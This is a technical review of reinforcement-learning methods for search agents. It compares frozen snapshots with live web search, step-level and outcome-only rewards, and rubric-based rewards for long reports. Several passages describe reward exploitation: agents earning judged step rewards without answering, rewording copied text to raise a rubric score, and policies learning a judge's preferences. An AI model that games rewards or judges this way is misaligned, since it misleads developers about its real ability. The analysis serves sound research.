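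AgentCPM-Explore attributes much of the noise in its rewards to the unstable live web, and reinforcement learning raised its agent's GAIA score by only 3.8 points. In LiteResearcher's local environment, the gain was 15.7 points. The two projects also used different training data, so it isn't clear how much of this difference comes from stability.

In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026) also found that training on a frozen snapshot transferred to live search. They trained an agent with 1.7 billion parameters in DeepResearchGym's snapshot. With live search, it averaged 66.0% on seven sets of multi-step questions, matching or beating earlier agents of up to 7 billion parameters.

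Their method is also relevant to the filtering that Wan and colleagues used. Many developers throw out questions on which every attempt gets the same score, because GRPO learns nothing from them. Coelho and colleagues returned them to the pool, and found that about 20% of the questions became useful later as the agent changed.

### Learning from stored trajectories

Zhou and colleagues trained an agent in two stages, neither of which runs new searches. They first collected 33,000 successful trajectories from stronger models working on the live web, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate them. The trained model then made several attempts at each task, and a judge scored them, which gave about 21,000 pairs of a better and a worse attempt at the same task. The second stage trained the model on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better attempt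 in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

The resulting agent, OffSeeker, performed about as well as WebExplorer-8B, which had trained by reinforcement learning on the live web. OffSeeker scored higher on GAIA (51.5 against 47.6), Humanity's Last Exam and WebWalkerQA, and lower on xbench-DeepSearch and both versions of BrowseComp. The largest gap was on the Chinese version of BrowseComp (26.6 against 31.8). BrowseComp needs some of the longest searches, so practice with a responsive environment may matter most there, although the two agents also trained on different questions.

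Zhou and colleagues put their search fees for training at zero and found that 50 steps of GRPO on the live web cost about $350. But the stored trajectories also came from the live web. Their generated questions needed an average of 11 tool calls each, so collecting 33,000 trajectories took several hundred thousand calls. The savings come when other groups reuse the published data, which is free.

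Most of OffSeeker's ability came from imitation. DPO added 1.0 to 3.9 points per benchmark, including 2.2 on BrowseComp. Reinforcement learning had added 10.9 points on that benchmark to WebSailor-V2, a larger model. LiteResearcher also began by imitating a stronger agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, which brought it to 55.6% on GAIA. Reinforcement learning with a local search index then raised its score to 71.3%, slightly above Tongyi DeepResearch's 70.9%. Developers can therefore avoid live search fees without giving up reinforcement learning.

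### Long reports

None of these training comparisons involves long reports. Nearly all use questions with short answers, and WideSearch requires tables. Wan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. Open-ended questions have too many good answers to check against a list.

Ning and colleagues tested long reports but trained no agents. They replaced the commercial search service in existing systems with their frozen snapshot and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the reports on 1,000 questions. For GPT-Researcher, the strongest system they tested with both kinds of search, the snapshot raised coverage of the expected points from 60.6 to 64.7 but lowered the share of citations that supported their claims from 89.1 to 85.4. The systems' ranking stayed broadly the same.

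The rise in coverage probably overstates how well the snapshot works. Ning and colleagues took the expected points used for marking from ClueWeb22 pages that real users had clicked on. The system in this test also searched ClueWeb22, which gave it an advantage that the commercial services didn't have.

Citation quality also varied more than the other measures when the search service changed. Average scores were similar, but reports on the same question often had well-supported citations under one service and poorly supported citations under the other. An agent trained to write cited reports would get much of its reward from its citations, so the choice of environment could matter more for it than for an agent trained to find a single date.

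## Should each search step be rewarded, or only the final answer?

Most of the agents described so far were rewarded only for their final answer, but many researchers have also tried rewarding the searches along the way. On questions that need two or three searches, the best-controlled comparison found that step rewards helped in some settings, hurt in others, and produced no average gain. On searches that run to dozens of steps, several teams report that step rewards beat rewarding only the final answer, usually by one to five points, but each team was testing its own method and none tested long reports.

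### One score for dozens of searches

GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same advantage, which is tolerable when the attempt contains two searches. But Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* that deep search attempts often run to more than 20 steps and still receive a single right-or-wrong reward. Their agent averaged about 38 turns per question on BrowseComp. When such an attempt fails, training makes every search in it less likely, including the good ones.

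*SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) gives an example in which an agent is asked which American actor, born on 15 February 1914, stars in *An Annapolis Story*. The agent had correctly identified Kevin McCarthy and only needed to check his date of birth. Its query left out the word "actor", so the search engine returned the politician Kevin McCarthy, born in 1965, and the agent answered "Not Found". Outcome-only training would penalise the step that identified the actor as heavily as the careless query.

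Rewarding only the final answer can also reinforce unhelpful searches when an agent succeeds by luck. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, found that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia used by Search-R1 and many later agents lacked supporting pages for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. An agent rewarded only for its final answers still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, presumably from memory. On 866 of them, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so GRPO reinforced whatever searches the successful attempts contained.

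An outcome reward gives no training signal when every attempt in a group earns the same reward, even if one attempt found the answer in two precise searches and another stumbled on it after eight. In *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this happened in 41% to 48% of training groups, depending on the size of the model.

### Ways to score a step

The most direct approach is to judge each search. In SmartSearch, Wen and colleagues use a rule to mark a query as redundant if it returns too many pages the agent has already seen. A small model, given the correct answer, judges whether the query was necessary and whether the results contained what the agent was looking for. A correct attempt starts at 1 and loses a little for each bad query, while a wrong attempt starts at 0 and gains a little for each good one, within limits. Because this still produces one score for the whole attempt, they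 also have the small model rewrite each bad query and let the agent continue from there, so that a group includes attempts that are identical up to one search.

*Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) introduced PPR, which uses a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model to score each step against written principles such as correctness and proper format. PPR then adjusts the scores so that they are never positive when the final answer is wrong and never negative when it is right. A good search in a failed attempt can therefore receive a step reward of zero at best.

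Information gain needs no judge. A step earns the amount by which it raises the probability that a language model assigns to the known answer. IGPO measures this with the model in training. *CIGPO* (2026), a variant, uses a frozen reference model, so that the measure doesn't drift as the policy changes:

$$\Delta_t = \log p(y^* \mid q, e_{\le t}) - \log p(y^* \mid q, e_{<t})$$

Here *y\** is the known answer, *q* the question, and *e* the evidence gathered either through step *t* or only before it. A search earns log 4, or about 1.39, whether it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4 or from 0.01 to 0.04. StepSearch instead approximates the gain from documents. *OASES* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as follows. GPT-4o writes reference queries in advance, and each of the agent's searches earns credit for bringing its results closer to the reference documents and loses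 some for repetition.

Another approach compares what happens after a step. Tree-GRPO lets the agent continue from the middle of an attempt in several ways. The continuations share every earlier step, so any difference in their results must come from what the agent did after the branch. Each branch requires more searches, so *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain to decide where to branch. GiGPO avoids extra branches by comparing steps from separate attempts in which the agent was in nearly the same situation.

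ARBOR scores the search process with rubrics that it reuses across questions. A language model reads the best and worst attempts at a question and drafts criteria about search behaviour. The system keeps a criterion only if it separates the attempts and its scores rise with the accuracy of the answers. It periodically merges the drafts into general criteria and drops any that stop being informative. The most used criterion, "Precise Entity-Attribute Targeting with Canonical Framing", scored 101 groups. A judge compares pairs of attempts on two criteria at a time, and the result adds a small amount to each attempt's reward, so attempts with equally right or equally wrong answers can receive different rewards.

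Developers now produce hard questions with programs that build each one from a chain of facts, which provides a list of what the agent must find. Evidence tracing uses that list to reward individual steps. In *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a judge identifies the step at which the agent first saw support for each fact, and that step earns 1/*K* per new fact, where *K* is the number of facts. One question has seven facts, including that the Carpe Diem Tour ended in 2012 and that the film *Lincoln* came out the same year, so a search that first turned up both would earn 2/7. Where possible, the method compares steps taken by agents that had already found the same facts. C-GRPO, an earlier method, rewards correct answers and well-supported citations but gives each attempt a single score.

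*Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAPO, a method that arranges the facts as a network and gives larger rewards for finding names closer to the answer. If the question asks for the birthplace of the director of *Inception*, the agent gets a reward of 1 for finding London, 1/2 for finding Christopher Nolan, who is one link away, and 1/4 for finding a name two links away. It gets the same reward again when it first uses the name in its reasoning.

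Wu and colleagues' method, SSPO, has no step reward and changes only how heavily training penalises the steps of a failed attempt. A second copy of the model receives short pieces of evidence for the correct answer and estimates how likely each of the agent's steps is. The penalty for a step shrinks if this copy gives it a higher probability than the agent did, and grows, up to a limit, if the probability is lower.

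### A step reward that adds up to the outcome

OASES, the method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, pays each search for how much it improves the answer the agent could give. After every search, the program asks the model to answer the original question from the evidence so far, and compares that answer with the known one by F1 score. If γ_t is the score after step *t*, the step earns

$$g_t = \gamma_t - \gamma_{t-1}$$

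Suppose the score is 0.1 before any search and then 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 after three searches. The steps earn 0.3, 0 and 0.5, which sum to 0.8, exactly the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. This always works, because each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$(\gamma_1-\gamma_0)+(\gamma_2-\gamma_1)+(\gamma_3-\gamma_2)=\gamma_3-\gamma_0$$

The starting score depends only on the question, so searching can't change it. The agent can therefore raise the total only by ending its search with evidence that supports a better answer, which the final reward already encourages. Useless searches earn nothing, however many the agent runs. A search that muddles the evidence and lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.2 earns −0.2, which the agent regains only if later searches raise the score again. The step rewards credit the searches that improved the evidence without giving the agent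 a new goal.

A separately judged reward gives the agent a new goal. If a judge gives 0.1 for every search that looks useful, an agent that makes ten such searches collects 1.0 whether or not it ever answers the question. This is presumably why SmartSearch caps the total reward for good queries and why PPR ties the sign of its step scores to the outcome.

Cancellation alone is not enough, because the total reward must also measure whether the agent answers correctly. EG-GRPO rewards each fact only once, so repeated searches add nothing, but its total is the share of listed facts the agent found, and an agent can find the facts and still answer wrongly. Information-gain rewards add up to the total rise in the correct answer's log-probability, which is closer to the goal, though a model may give the correct answer a high probability and then write something else. The argument also assumes that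 training credits each step with later gains as well as its own. Otherwise the agent learns to prefer quick gains over a search that helps two steps later.

OASES's total is only as reliable as its intermediate answers. One of Zhang, Chen and colleagues' worked examples asks for the birthday of the director of *The Opposite of Sex*, which is April 14, 1955. Before searching, the model guessed April 20, 1962 and scored 0.333 for the word "April". The first search named the director, Don Roos, but gave no date, and the model then guessed April 14, 1950 and scored 0.667. The second search found the date. The first search earned its third of a point only because the new guess happened to have the right day, though an equal split between the two searches seems fair.

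In another example, the agent found that the East Sitting Hall of the White House was originally a reception room, and its final answer was correct. But its intermediate answer at that point was "2,161,000", a number copied from an example in the prompt, so the search that solved the question received no reward. This model had been trained only on searching. OASES also trains the same model on the intermediate answers, which adds about 18% to the text it generates during training.

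That extra practice was essential. Without it, step rewards scored by GPT-4o left the agent slightly worse than outcome-only training on HotpotQA (57.4 against 58.4) and Musique (28.2 against 28.8), though slightly better on 2Wiki. Poor scores can make the sum misleading even if it is sound in principle.

### The controlled comparison

Zhao and colleagues reimplemented four methods in the same code: outcome-only reward in the style of Search-R1, GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO. They trained each on the same 9,000 multi-step questions, allowing at most four searches per question over a copy of Wikipedia with its missing pages restored. They repeated this with three starting models and two formats for search commands, the one Qwen models had learned in earlier training and the simpler tags that Search-R1 uses. The scores below are the percentage of exact matches, averaged over five question sets.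 The last row averages the five settings.

| Starting model and command format | Outcome only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen format | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen format | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, simple tags | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, simple tags | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, simple tags | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |
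| Average | 44.4 | 44.4 | 38.7 | 42.6 |

Outcome-only reward came first in three of the five settings, but two of those wins were by less than a point, and its average is level with GiGPO's. Testing each model four times reduced the noise from sampling answers but not from training, so gaps of a point or two mean little. IGPO nearly matched the leader on Qwen3-8B but fell almost 16 points behind on the base model, where the agent ended up searching exactly once per question. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a weak model's probabilities are too unreliable to show whether a search helped.

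Changes unrelated to the reward mattered as much. Switching the command format moved Qwen3-8B's outcome-only score by seven points. Training on the incomplete Wikipedia lowered scores by two to six points and dropped the outcome-only method from first to third. Removing the unanswerable questions shrank the difference between the two Wikipedia copies to about one point or less. A team that tests a new step reward on the old corpus could easily mistake one of these effects for an improvement from the reward.

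Step rewards changed how the agents searched. Zhao and colleagues had each trained Qwen3-8B agent work through 2,000 unused questions, and asked the untrained model to write a query at every step for comparison. The GiGPO agent's queries found 49.6% of the supporting documents, compared with 40.0% for the untrained model's, but it stopped soonest, after 1.7 searches on average. The IGPO agent searched three times, and 40% of what it retrieved repeated earlier results. The researchers attribute GiGPO's early stopping to its discounting, which favours steps near the end of an attempt. They attribute IGPO's extra searching to its information-gain reward, which dominates when the answer is wrong and so pushes the agent to keep searching. The extra searching did little harm here, since IGPO had the highest accuracy on these questions.

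The agent trained only on final-answer rewards repeated itself less than the untrained model but wrote worse queries, finding 37.2% of the supporting documents compared with the untrained model's 41.7%.

The study covers only one of the two situations in which step rewards might help. Its questions almost never need more than eight searches. When the limit rose from four searches to 32 in both training and testing, three of the methods lost about five points and Tree-GRPO's score did not change. The comparison also leaves out SmartSearch, PPR, ARBOR, OASES and every method that traces evidence.

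### Gains over outcome-only training

Papers that introduce a method tend to lead with a comparison against other published agents, which differ in many ways besides the reward. OASES averaged an F1 score of 50.0 on five question sets, against 42.1 for Search-R1. But when Zhang, Chen and colleagues removed both the step rewards and the practice on intermediate answers from OASES, its F1 on three of those sets fell by only about two points. Their two tables also give different scores for the full method on 2Wiki, 58.1 and 59.7, a difference almost as large as that drop.

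The table below includes only comparisons in which the same team also trained the same starting model with outcome-only reward. The figures are averages over the listed tests.

| Method | Model | Tests | Outcome only | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartSearch | Qwen2.5-3B | Four multi-step sets, exact match | 34.8 | 37.5 |
| OASES | Qwen2.5-7B | Three multi-step sets, F1 | 48.4 | 50.3 |
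| ARBOR | Qwen3-8B | Four multi-step sets, exact match | 46.9 | 48.9 |
| SSPO | Qwen3-8B | BrowseComp, GAIA, FRAMES | 43.6 | 46.0 |
| C-GRPO | Qwen3-4B | Five long-search tests | 27.3 | 28.6 |
| EG-GRPO | Qwen3-4B | Five long-search tests | 27.3 | 32.3 |
| C-GRPO | Qwen3-30B | Five long-search tests | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| EG-GRPO | Qwen3-30B | Five long-search tests | 30.6 | 34.3 |
| SAPO | Qwen3-8B | Four long-search tests | 23.9 | 25.4 |
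| SAPO | Qwen3-30B | Four long-search tests | 44.3 | 58.6 |

Apart from the last row, the gains run from 1.3 to 5.0 points. On the multi-step question sets they are around two points, no larger than the differences Zhao and colleagues got by changing the corpus. PPR and StepSearch have no matched comparison of this kind. With a 3B model, Wen and colleagues scored PPR at 29.4 and StepSearch at 30.1, against 24.5 for Search-R1. But in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' tests with a 7B model, StepSearch led Search-R1 by less than a point and trailed R1-Searcher, which like Search-R1 is trained on outcomes, by more than three points.

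Judging queries helped SmartSearch most before reinforcement learning began. Discarding imitation examples that contained bad queries raised exact match from 28.7% to 31.7% while using only 60% of the data. Adding the same judgements to the reward during reinforcement learning raised exact match by one point, and most of the remaining gain came from rewriting bad queries.

ARBOR's gains depend on the measure. The 8B agent improved by 2.0 points on exact match and by 4.2 when a judge compared its answers with the known ones. The judge, Qwen3-Plus, had also scored the searches during training, which is a reason to doubt its scores, but a different developer's model confirmed the trend. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also report that the rubrics cut the share of groups in which every attempt got the same reward from 40.7% to 23.4%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because noise would separate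 the attempts just as well. In the same study, rubrics written separately for each question also separated the attempts, but they left the 14B agent 4.1 points below GRPO.

The tests on long searches give better evidence for rewarding individual steps. Under plain GRPO, Luo and colleagues' 4B agent made far fewer tool calls as training went on, and the share of needed facts it found did not steadily improve. With EG-GRPO, tool calls fell more gradually and the share rose. GAIA accuracy went from 34.8% to 45.9%. Part of that gain may come from a lucky choice of weight for the step reward, since the published comparison of weights uses the benchmarks themselves, and GAIA accuracy was only 37.2% at twice the chosen weight. GiGPO, which matched outcome-only reward in Zhao and colleagues' study, averaged 2.5 points below it on the 4B model in Luo and colleagues' tests and slightly above it on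 the 30B model.

A second team needs to reproduce SAPO's largest result. SAPO raised the 30B model's BrowseComp accuracy to 42.8%, from 14.9% under GRPO, but raised the 8B model's by only 0.6 points. EG-GRPO started from the same 30B model, also used information about which facts each question required, and raised BrowseComp accuracy by 0.8 points. The two teams used different questions, tools and imitation data, and neither team's ablations explain so large a difference.

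### The case for rewarding only the answer

Rewarding only the final answer requires a question, an answer and an easy way to check it. Step rewards also need supporting data, which can be wrong. SSPO needed DeepSeek-V3.2 to collect evidence for about 6,000 questions, and SAPO needs a network of facts for each question. When Liu, Feng and colleagues corrupted 30% of those networks, the 8B agent's score on the Chinese BrowseComp fell from 22.2 to between 17.9 and 19.0, below the 19.7 that GRPO reached without a network. Added computing time is a weaker objection to step rewards. SAPO lengthened each training step by about 1% and SSPO by about 5%, although ARPO, which branches from the middle of attempts, added 24% and scored below GRPO on all four tests.

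Each extra score also gives the policy something else to exploit, especially when a judge supplies it. In ablations, doubling the weight of SAPO's step signal took the 8B agent from above GRPO to below it on BrowseComp and GAIA. The agent may have begun collecting names for their own sake, but noisier updates could also produce this result.

Small design choices can also turn a gain into a loss. On a subset of BrowseComp, Wu and colleagues' agent scored 12.8 with GRPO and 14.5 with SSPO, but 11.8 when they applied the same evidence to single tokens instead of whole steps. Training the agent to imitate the informed copy directly also gave 11.8. It shortened the agent's searches too, because the copy has already seen the evidence and needs only 3.5 turns, while the agent needs 17.7.

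Outcome-only reward can also be exploited, since it rewards lucky guesses and lets an agent learn to stop early. For questions that take two or three searches, a complete corpus and the right command format are more worthwhile than a step reward. For searches of dozens of steps, crediting the step that found a needed fact probably helps. Testing every method in the same code, as Zhao and colleagues did, but on questions as hard as BrowseComp's, would settle much of what remains in doubt.

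These methods are also hard to apply to long reports, because each one uses a known answer at some point. OASES and information gain compare each step with it, SmartSearch shows it to the judge, and ARBOR uses it to decide which rubrics to keep. Liu, Feng and colleagues state that SAPO does not directly apply to open-ended writing, where there is no answer for the network to lead to. EG-GRPO's list of facts is the easiest part to adapt, since a developer could list the points a good report should cover and credit the search that first found each one.

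## How can a long report without a single right answer be rewarded?

Most projects that train agents to write long reports use a judge with a rubric. DR Tulu, the best-documented agent trained this way, gained about 12 points on average across four long-report benchmarks and matched OpenAI's deep research product. Later projects got comparable gains with less computing power or with rubrics from other sources. But language models, not human readers, graded the benchmarks used to measure these gains.

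### The rubric score

Shao and colleagues, who built DR Tulu, compute the score of a report as

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, m_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Here *w* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *m* is the judge's mark for it, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight. The denominator is the sum of the positive weights only, so a report that meets every positive criterion and commits no fault scores 1.

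Suppose the rubric for a question about two treatments for a disease gives 3 points for comparing survival rates, 2 for describing side effects and 1 for citing current guidelines, and deducts 2 for copying passages from a source. One report compares the survival rates fully, earns half credit on side effects, ignores the guidelines and copies a passage. Its score is (3×1 + 2×0.5 + 1×0 − 2×1)/6 = 2/6, where 6 is the total of the positive points. If the agent rewords the copied passage, the score doubles to 4/6, although the report contains no new information.

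People can write good rubrics, but it takes them a long time. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of deep-research questions with more than 2,500 expert-written criteria. It took over 2,800 hours of labour, more than an hour per criterion. Even the leading agents, including Google's and OpenAI's, met under 68% of the criteria on average. They lost marks mostly because they missed context that was only implicit in the question and reasoned poorly about what they had retrieved.

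Training needs thousands of questions, so developers have language models write the rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 method by Gunjal and colleagues, a strong model (OpenAI's o3) first answers each question, and the rubric comes from that answer. Shao and colleagues object that such a rubric stays fixed during training and can't contain anything the answering model didn't know. That is a real handicap for research questions, which often turn on recent or specialised sources. (Other developers extract rubrics from published papers, mainly to train models that write research plans.)

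### How DR Tulu's rubrics change during training

The model trained to imitate 16,000 trajectories was then trained with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 new questions. Roughly 5,000 came from users of search-enabled chatbots and a scientific literature assistant. The other 4,000 and their rubrics came from *Rubrics as Rewards*.

For each of the 5,000 questions, the program searches the web and gives the results to GPT-4.1, which writes a starting rubric. Its criteria stay in use throughout training. Searching first makes them more specific. Shao and colleagues call a criterion assertive if it states a particular fact, such as "The response should mention benchmarks A and B". A criterion that only requires the response to discuss benchmarks is not assertive, and an agent can satisfy it with a vague sentence or an invented fact. Of the criteria written after a search, 56% were assertive,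 compared with 22% of those a model wrote without one. A second model with web access rated the assertive criteria 97% accurate when they were written after a search and 94% accurate when they were not.

The rubric then changes as the policy does. At each step the policy makes several attempts at a question. GPT-4.1 reads the attempts, the pages each one retrieved and the current rubric, then writes up to five new criteria that separate the better attempts from the worse ones. A positive criterion might reward a relevant finding that one attempt included but the rubric lacked. A negative criterion penalizes a fault, such as copying retrieved text word for word, which raises citation precision because a copied sentence always matches its source.

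A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, marks every attempt on every criterion. The program then deletes any added criterion on which all the attempts got the same mark, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their marks, and keeps only the top few. These deletions lose no training signal at that step, because a shared mark cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. But the rule also deletes criteria that every attempt fails, and some of those may describe what the policy most needs to learn. As with ARBOR's rubrics, a wide spread of marks may also come from noise in the judging.

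Evolving rubrics can catch faults that the developers didn't foresee. In a small demonstration, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B repeatedly on one request, for a survey of methods that combine language models with document search. The rubric started with one criterion, that the response mention the first paper to propose the idea. Some attempts contained irrelevant Python code, a known quirk of Qwen models. GPT-4.1 added criteria penalizing the code, which then became rarer than in a run that kept the original criterion.

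Three smaller rewards supplement the rubric. The first gives credit for up to three searches, and the second for correct formatting. For the third, a judge checks each claim against its cited passages, rating how well they support the claim (1, 0.5 or 0) and whether they are relevant (1 or 0). The claim's score is the F1 of the two ratings. A claim whose passages are relevant but only partly support it gets 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.67.

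### What DR Tulu gained

The table gives Shao and colleagues' scores at successive points in training. All the rows except the last start from Qwen3-8B.

| System | ScholarQA (science) | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| After imitation | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| 1,000 steps, Qwen3-8B as judge | 85.3 | 39.7 | 69.2 | 39.1 | 58.3 |
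| 1,000 steps, GPT models as judges | 85.8 | 42.2 | 70.2 | 40.1 | 59.6 |
| Final DR Tulu | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| OpenAI deep research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

The published average after imitation is 53.9, but the four scores in that row average 54.5. With either figure, imitation contributed about twice as much as reinforcement learning.

DR Tulu's average is 0.7 points above that of OpenAI's product, entirely because of ScholarQA. OpenAI's product scored 1.0 to 3.5 points higher on the other three benchmarks. On ScholarQA, the two covered almost the same share of the required content (92.4% against 91.5%), but DR Tulu's citations had much higher precision (90.5 against 77.4) and recall (71.6 against 43.1). Some of the citation gap may reflect a difference in format. DR Tulu links each claim to a short passage, while OpenAI's product gives only web addresses,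 so the testers had to download the pages and search the full text. Roughly matching OpenAI's product is still impressive for a model of this size, which cost about $0.002 per ScholarQA question against $1.80 for the product.

Better citations also account for about 70% of what reinforcement learning added on ScholarQA. The two citation parts of the score rose by 25.2 and 20.0 points, and the two content parts by 11.0 and 7.8. ScholarQA improved sooner than HealthBench. After 1,000 steps, it had gained 13.5 of the 16 points it eventually gained, while HealthBench had gained only 4.1 of its eventual 14.7.

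Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward after 650 steps. In a matched test, leaving it on until step 1,300 gave an average of 60.6, compared with 61.2 when it was switched off. They conclude that the rubric drove the gains. But both versions had trained with the citation reward for the first 650 steps, so the test can't show how much of the early jump in citation scores came from that reward.

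### Which parts of the recipe matter

To see how much the source of the rubrics matters, Shao and colleagues trained three versions for 500 steps with fixed rubrics. The first used one general rubric for every question, and its average went from 54.7 before training to 54.8. Its ScholarQA score rose by 7.2 points, but the other three scores fell by 1.5 to 3.6. The second used question-specific rubrics written without a search and averaged 55.6. The third used rubrics written after a search and averaged 56.7.

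Even the best version did little or no better than the starting model outside ScholarQA. HealthBench rose by 0.4 points, DeepResearch Bench fell by 0.1 and ResearchQA fell by 1.7. All three versions trained only on scientific literature questions, which may be why ScholarQA was the only benchmark that improved much. The comparison shows that a poorly chosen rubric can make an agent worse at most tasks while raising its score on one.

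Evolving rubrics raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points over fixed search-based rubrics, and the gap widened as training went on. Both kinds of rubric beat a control run with random rewards. Evolving rubrics are the method's most distinctive feature, but their gain is modest. Most of DR Tulu's improvement seems to come from long training on reasonable question-specific criteria.

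A small model can also serve as the judge, at least early in training. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, replaced the GPT models as both rubric writer and judge, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3 instead of 59.6. Shao and colleagues infer that the method doesn't depend on a stronger proprietary model, but with the small judge, ScholarQA rose by 13 points and no other benchmark rose by more than 1.6. The GPT-judged run made most of its gains on health and general questions after step 1,000, where the small-judge test ended.

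Shao and colleagues offer several explanations for why the run that skipped imitation earned more training reward but did worse on the benchmarks. A policy may learn its judge's preferences, or the training rubrics may leave out qualities that the benchmarks measure. They also suspect that a weak starting model makes the problem worse, because when every attempt is poor, the judge can compare only superficial differences. Within a single run, reward and test scores usually rose together.

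### Writing the rubric before the question

The methods so far all start with a question and have a model work out what a good answer should contain. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order. A program picks a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers, and a model splits it into a tree of sub-questions, each with documents that help answer it. A tree on coral bleaching, for example, might branch into causes, recovery and monitoring, and the causes into water temperature and pollution. The model then works up from the ends of the branches, turning them into criteria and writing one broad question that covers them. The rubric therefore tests only what the question was meant to cover, and each factual criterion has a source.

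The trees have about 55 sub-questions each, and the finished rubrics average seven criteria. GPT-5.1 checked every question and rubric, revised 91.5% of them and discarded 7.9%, leaving 9,064 questions with rubrics. At the rate of over an hour per criterion in *ResearchRubrics*, people would have needed about 30 working years to write that many criteria. The program's model calls cost $180.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues also started from Qwen3-8B. After imitating only 200 trajectories, their model averaged 60.8 on ScholarQA, ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench, compared with 59.9 for DR Tulu after imitating 16,000. Reinforcement learning in a local copy of the two collections then raised their model's average to 68.3, measured with live web search. Half of the reward came from the rubric, and the rest came from formatting, citations and use of search.

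The paper compares this score with 68.2 for a version of DR Tulu saved after 1,900 steps, which took about 9,700 GPU hours to train, against 750 for DeepRubric. The final DR Tulu averages 69.8 on these benchmarks after 27,000 GPU hours, so DeepRubric comes within 1.5 points of it with about 3% of the GPU hours. GPU hours are a rough measure, because the projects used different hardware and DR Tulu had to wait for live web services. The number of attempts is a fairer measure, and DeepRubric needed about a seventh as many as the 1,900-step DR Tulu. Training DeepRubric for longer on the same questions didn't help, but doubling the number of questions raised its average to 69.4.

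To test the trees, Zhu, Wei and colleagues kept the questions and replaced the rubrics. After 75 training steps, the tree-based rubrics gave a score of 67.1, or 65.6 without GPT-5.1's revisions. Rubrics written from the question alone gave 64.8, and rubrics written after a search gave 63.3. Shao and colleagues found the opposite, that searching first helped. In both studies the gap between these last two kinds of rubric is under two points, with one published score per version, so it remains unclear whether a quick search before writing a rubric is worthwhile. The test also favours the trees, since the questions came from them, and the method can't build a tree for a question that a user has already asked.

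A second test needs no benchmark. Zhu, Wei and colleagues took reports on 750 questions and made a corrupted copy of each by changing three to five facts, such as a name, a date or a negation. A good rubric should score the original above the copy. The tree-based rubrics did so for 93.9% of the pairs (46 failures) and the search-based ones for 86.8% (99 failures). Because the better report in each pair is already known, the result doesn't depend on a judge's taste. But the test measures only whether a rubric detects factual errors, and a report can have every fact right and still answer the question badly.

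### Learning rubrics from expert preferences

Experts can pick the better of two reports much faster than they can write a rubric. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses such choices to train a model that writes rubrics. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs of reports, with three people judging each pair. The team had already removed weak reports, so both reports in a pair were reasonably good.

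The rubric writer receives a question and writes weighted criteria. A judge uses them to score two reports that experts have compared. The rubric writer receives a reward of +1 if the report most experts preferred scores higher, and −1 if it doesn't. Smaller rewards depend on formatting and a judge's opinion of the rubric. GRPO trains the writer on these rewards, just as it trains a research agent on the scores of its reports.

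The trained 30-billion-parameter model wrote rubrics that favoured the experts' choice in 65.7% of pairs from questions it had not seen, compared with 60.8% for rubrics written by GPT-5. When GPT-5 chose directly, without a rubric, it agreed with the experts 59.9% of the time. A general rubric written by people did so 48.8% of the time, no better than chance. Training with the experts' choices as the only reward gave 64.8%, so nearly all the benefit came from them.

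Two experts agreed on which report in a pair was better 71.4% of the time, and Lv and colleagues treat this as a practical ceiling on the model's accuracy. The true ceiling must be somewhat higher, because each label is the majority view of three people, and a perfect predictor of that majority would match it more often than one expert matches another. Experts often disagree about which of two decent reports is better, so any reward for report quality has an imprecise target.

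The team then used the rubrics to train Tongyi DeepResearch inside a workflow that keeps separate notes, plans and drafts. Its score on DeepResearch Bench rose from 41.8 to 49.3, slightly below Google's Gemini product, which scored 49.7. The same procedure reached only 43.4 with GPT-5's rubrics and 42.9 with a general rubric.

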